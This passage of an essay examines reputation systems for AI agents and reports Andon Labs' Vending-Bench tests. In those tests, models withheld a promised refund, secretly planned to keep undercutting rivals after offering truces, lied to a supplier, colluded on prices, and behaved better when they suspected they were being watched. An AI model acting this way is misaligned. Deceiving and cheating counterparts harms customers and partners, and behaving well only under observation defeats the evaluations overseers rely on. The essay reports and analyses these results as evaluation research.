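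Friedman and Resnick also suggested that a trusted body could issue each person one identifier that the person could not replace. That would be harder for AI agents, because one company can start thousands of them in an afternoon. The issuer would need to know who was behind each agent.

Several proposals would make that connection. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to a particular agent and to its user, its developer and the deployer who makes it available for use. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that people and firms could refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier. It also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

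*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual copies, so that investigators can tell which of several identical agents did something. To judge the risk of a broken promise, the supplier in the example also needs to know the version and the firm, because otherwise he can't tell which row of the table applies to him.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes including the provider in each agent's name and attaching reputation scores to a lasting identifier. If attackers compromised several agents from one provider at once, investigators might suspect that the agents shared a weakness. Onlookers could reason the same way about broken promises and become wary of all that provider's agents.

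### Records of how agents have behaved

Some systems for recording agents' conduct already exist, including ERC-8004, a standard for blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together). *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models reputation in markets where new identities are cheap, describes the standard's three registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for validation. Anyone can read the feedback, but an agent with a bad record can often get a new identity cheaply.

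The model in *Tempting the Agent* keeps an agent's rating separate from the amount of evidence behind it. A marketplace can therefore distinguish an agent with perfect marks from three clients from one with perfect marks from three thousand, and could require a long record if it wanted newcomers to earn trust first. Different marketplaces may also calculate different ratings from the same feedback, so an agent could have a good reputation in one and a poor one in another.

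All this relies on honest feedback. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), whose figures run to 1 September 2026, counts 530,266 registrations under ERC-8004 and 505,567 pieces of feedback from only 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 each. On the blockchain BNB Chain, 29,626 entries came from 108 addresses, and on Gnosis, another blockchain, every entry came from a single address. A firm that tests agents for a living might post hundreds of honest ratings, so these figures do not prove fraud. But one person can control many addresses, so dues do not deter a cheat who can fake having paid them by writing a new agent a long and excellent record.

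*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) presents Cairn, a shared log of ratings. Agents check it before they use a data source, a tool or another agent, and add a rating afterwards. Cairn treats small variations in an identifier as the same name, but that would not help against an agent that adopted an entirely new name.

A log of this kind could protect even an agent whose future business is worth nothing to others, because that agent could use it to warn strangers. A person who dealt with an agent directly would have less protection. Agents write the ratings in Cairn, so someone without an agent would have no obvious way to add a rating.

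### A refund of $3.50

Andon Labs' main test, Vending-Bench, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with 500 dollars, orders stock, negotiates with suppliers by email, sets prices and answers complaints. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which describes the current version.

In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 4.6, whose instructions began "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" (quoted in Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). When a simulated customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, the model promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it. It reasoned that every dollar counted and that answering more emails would take time worth more than the refund. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" as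 a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Its average final balance was $8,017.59.

According to Inc., the model considered the risk of bad reviews before it decided not to pay. That risk was probably imaginary, because in the sales model Andon Labs described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), demand depends on factors such as price, product variety, season and weather, but not on how the machine has treated earlier customers. Unless Andon Labs has since changed this, Bonnie could complain to the model but could not discourage anyone else from buying from it.

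In the condition g ≤ s × V, s was therefore zero for customers. The episode shows that a model under this instruction would cheat a counterpart it didn't need when no third party could react. It doesn't show what the model would have done if news of the broken promise could have reduced its sales. A small drop in sales would have made the refund worth paying. In a later test, a drink that cost $1.50 sold for about $2.15, a profit of about 65 cents, so losing six sales would have cost more than the $3.50 refund.

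### Eleven broken truces

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines and can email one another, trade and send money. In July 2026 Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that each model's task was to make more money than the others. The Japanese site TechFeed adds that each model knew its competitors were AIs, but that human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

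| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truces broken across all runs | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Refunds to customers | $8.54 | $655 | not reported |
| Approximate final balance | $7,000 | $7,400 | $3,200 |

Both outlets cite Andon Labs for the same count of broken truces. The refund figures come from TechRepublic, which says Opus 5 paid its $8.54 over six runs. TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 reached a record balance of $11,182 in the competition, but TechFeed makes clear that this came from a separate test without competitors. Sol made the most money in the Arena.

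Most of the truces were promises not to undercut one another. TechFeed reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink and then charged $2.14. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and cut its own price. It later offered to end the price war, while planning in its written reasoning to look cooperative and keep undercutting the others on the most profitable products. It also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi for a week.

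Unlike Bonnie, a cheated competitor could warn somebody, either by emailing the third operator or by complaining to the simulation's management. Sol did ask management to punish Opus 5, but every complaint got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened. The third operator could refuse to make truces or trade, but as a competitor it had little else to withhold. The business also closed after a year, so a good reputation would soon be worthless, as in the chain-store puzzle.

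The competitors may nevertheless have learned to distrust Opus 5. If the 11 breaches came from the same six runs as the refunds, they averaged fewer than two per run. The competitors could have stopped trusting it after the first breach in a run, then trusted it again in the next because they had no memory of the last one. The totals don't show whether this happened or the competitors never learned.

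A model may also forget a breach within a run. TechFeed says one run takes 60 to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model can't process that much text at once, so it has to rely on summaries of what happened earlier. Andon Labs suggests in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that a model which summarised too often performed worse because it remembered less.

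The truces are also an awkward test of honesty, because many of them were price-fixing agreements. Real companies that made such agreements in the United States would risk prosecution, and Opus 5 once rejected a minimum price on the ground that it might break American competition law. A scrupulous operator would not have made these promises, and a company that breaks one usually helps its customers. The secret plan to undercut is good evidence that Opus 5 would deceive competitors under these instructions, but weaker evidence that it would break a lawful contract.

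The refunds don't have this problem. If Sol's $655 also covers six runs, Sol refunded customers about $109 per run, or 1.5 percent of its final balance, and still finished ahead. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. Sol paid refunds under the same rules, so the loss of future customers can't explain its conduct unless it wrongly expected that loss. The two models may also have received different numbers of complaints, which would explain part of the gap in refunds.

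### Models that suspect a simulation

Accounts of these tests usually say that the models knew the customers were not real. Claude World notes that Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time". A trade article, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, reports that the models in the July test also knew this. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes another Claude model, Fable 5, reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

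A model that believes its customers are simulated differs from a king who cheats his bankers, because it thinks there is no victim. It might treat a real customer better. But Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a test from real business. A model that mistook a real customer for a simulated one would cheat her for the same reason.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better, since someone may be watching. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishments the simulation might include. In one run it wondered whether it might "get reported" for colluding, noted that the rules did not forbid collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about a third. In another case it declined to collude because it thought doing so was risky and probably against the rules.

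Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 refused unethical actions mainly from fear of the consequences. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that "ethics and integrity" mattered more than short-term gains. The difference resembles Cole and Kehoe's distinction between ordinary and honest governments. Someone with nothing to offer and no way to complain would be safer with a model that reasoned like Sonnet 4.5, provided that its written reasoning reflected what determined its behaviour. Researchers can't take that for granted.

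### Agents that can see one another's past conduct

The vending tests had no record in which a cheated party could warn strangers, but other experiments include one. In the donation game, a donor can accept a loss to give a recipient a larger gain. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies language-model agents that play this game repeatedly and can gossip publicly about one another. No two agents meet more than once, so a recipient can never return the favor. Every recipient is therefore dispensable to its donor, and a self-interested donor has a reason to give only if others will treat it better afterwards.

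Suppose a donation takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 3, each agent is the donor in half of the rounds, and the discount factor is 0.9 per round. An agent that stops donating saves 1 now and an average of 0.5 in each later round, for a present value of 5.5. If every other agent knew and refused to donate to it again, it would lose an average of 1.5 in each later round, for a present value of 13.5. If only some of the others act on the gossip, the agent does better by continuing to donate only when at least 41 percent of them do. Without gossip, a self-interested agent would never donate.

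Agents that hear about a refusal also have to decide whether it was wrong. If onlookers think worse of an agent for refusing to help a known cheat, agents will be reluctant to punish cheats, and the threat that protects recipients becomes weaker. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examines language models as judges. In its model of a human population, everyone who isn't playing watches each donor and labels him good or bad, and later donors can act on the label. A donor who meant to give sometimes fails to by mistake, and may lose his good name.

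Experiments suggest that a record of past behavior helps, but its effect depends on the model. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of twelve agents play a donation game in which donors could see how recipients had behaved earlier. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with the most resources, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. All the groups had the same kind of record, so having one was not enough to make agents generous. Results also varied between runs, and these models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors.

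Siyue Ren and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents sustained more cooperation when they could form opinions of one another, gossip and cut off those they distrusted. They also found that the agents preferred to pass on good reports rather than bad ones. A cheated party depends on bad reports being passed on, so this preference would make that party less safe.

These designs give every agent the same chance that others will learn how it was treated. They can show that agents behave better when others are watching, but not whether an agent would treat a partner worse because it couldn't complain. Researchers could test this by letting some recipients publish a report but not others, telling donors which kind they were facing, and comparing the donations. The July vending test offers only a rough comparison. Opus 5 mistreated both competitors, who could complain, and customers, who could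 not warn anyone. But the complaints had no effect, so it had little reason to treat the two groups differently.

### Changes of model and instruction

Claude models have behaved very differently from one another in these tests. In May 2026 Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but showed none of the deception the lab had seen in Opus 4.6. Fable 5 then lied to a supplier about a competing offer, and Opus 5 broke its truces. Anyone who had judged Opus 4.8 by Opus 4.6, or Opus 5 by Opus 4.8, would have been wrong, so for these models, at least, the version's record was a better guide than the developer's.

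Instructions also affect how agents behave. TechRepublic cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour of every model. Most of the vending models had an instruction to make money but none about keeping promises. In an Arena test of another Claude model, Mythos Preview, the prompt included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*.

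Agents on real machines had the opposite fault. Andon Labs complained in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that they often put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit. Those agents used older models and dealt with real people, so the contrast has more than one possible cause. Their behavior still shows that an agent can treat customers well when they have no power over it, even if this is bad for business.

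Some of the better conduct may also come from poor judgment. Opus 4.8, the model that did not deceive anyone, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the previous version. A model so easily cheated may also miss chances to profit by cheating. Developers might make later models more perceptive without making them more honest, and such models would find more promises they could safely break.

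Andon Labs saw a possible sign of this in Fable 5, which lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. The company speculated that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an offence rather than on how much harm it did, but cautioned against reading too much into one evaluation. Fraud is also a more obvious crime than a misleading email to a supplier, so the model's training may have covered it better. If the speculation is right, such a model would first cheat people who have no way to report a broken promise.
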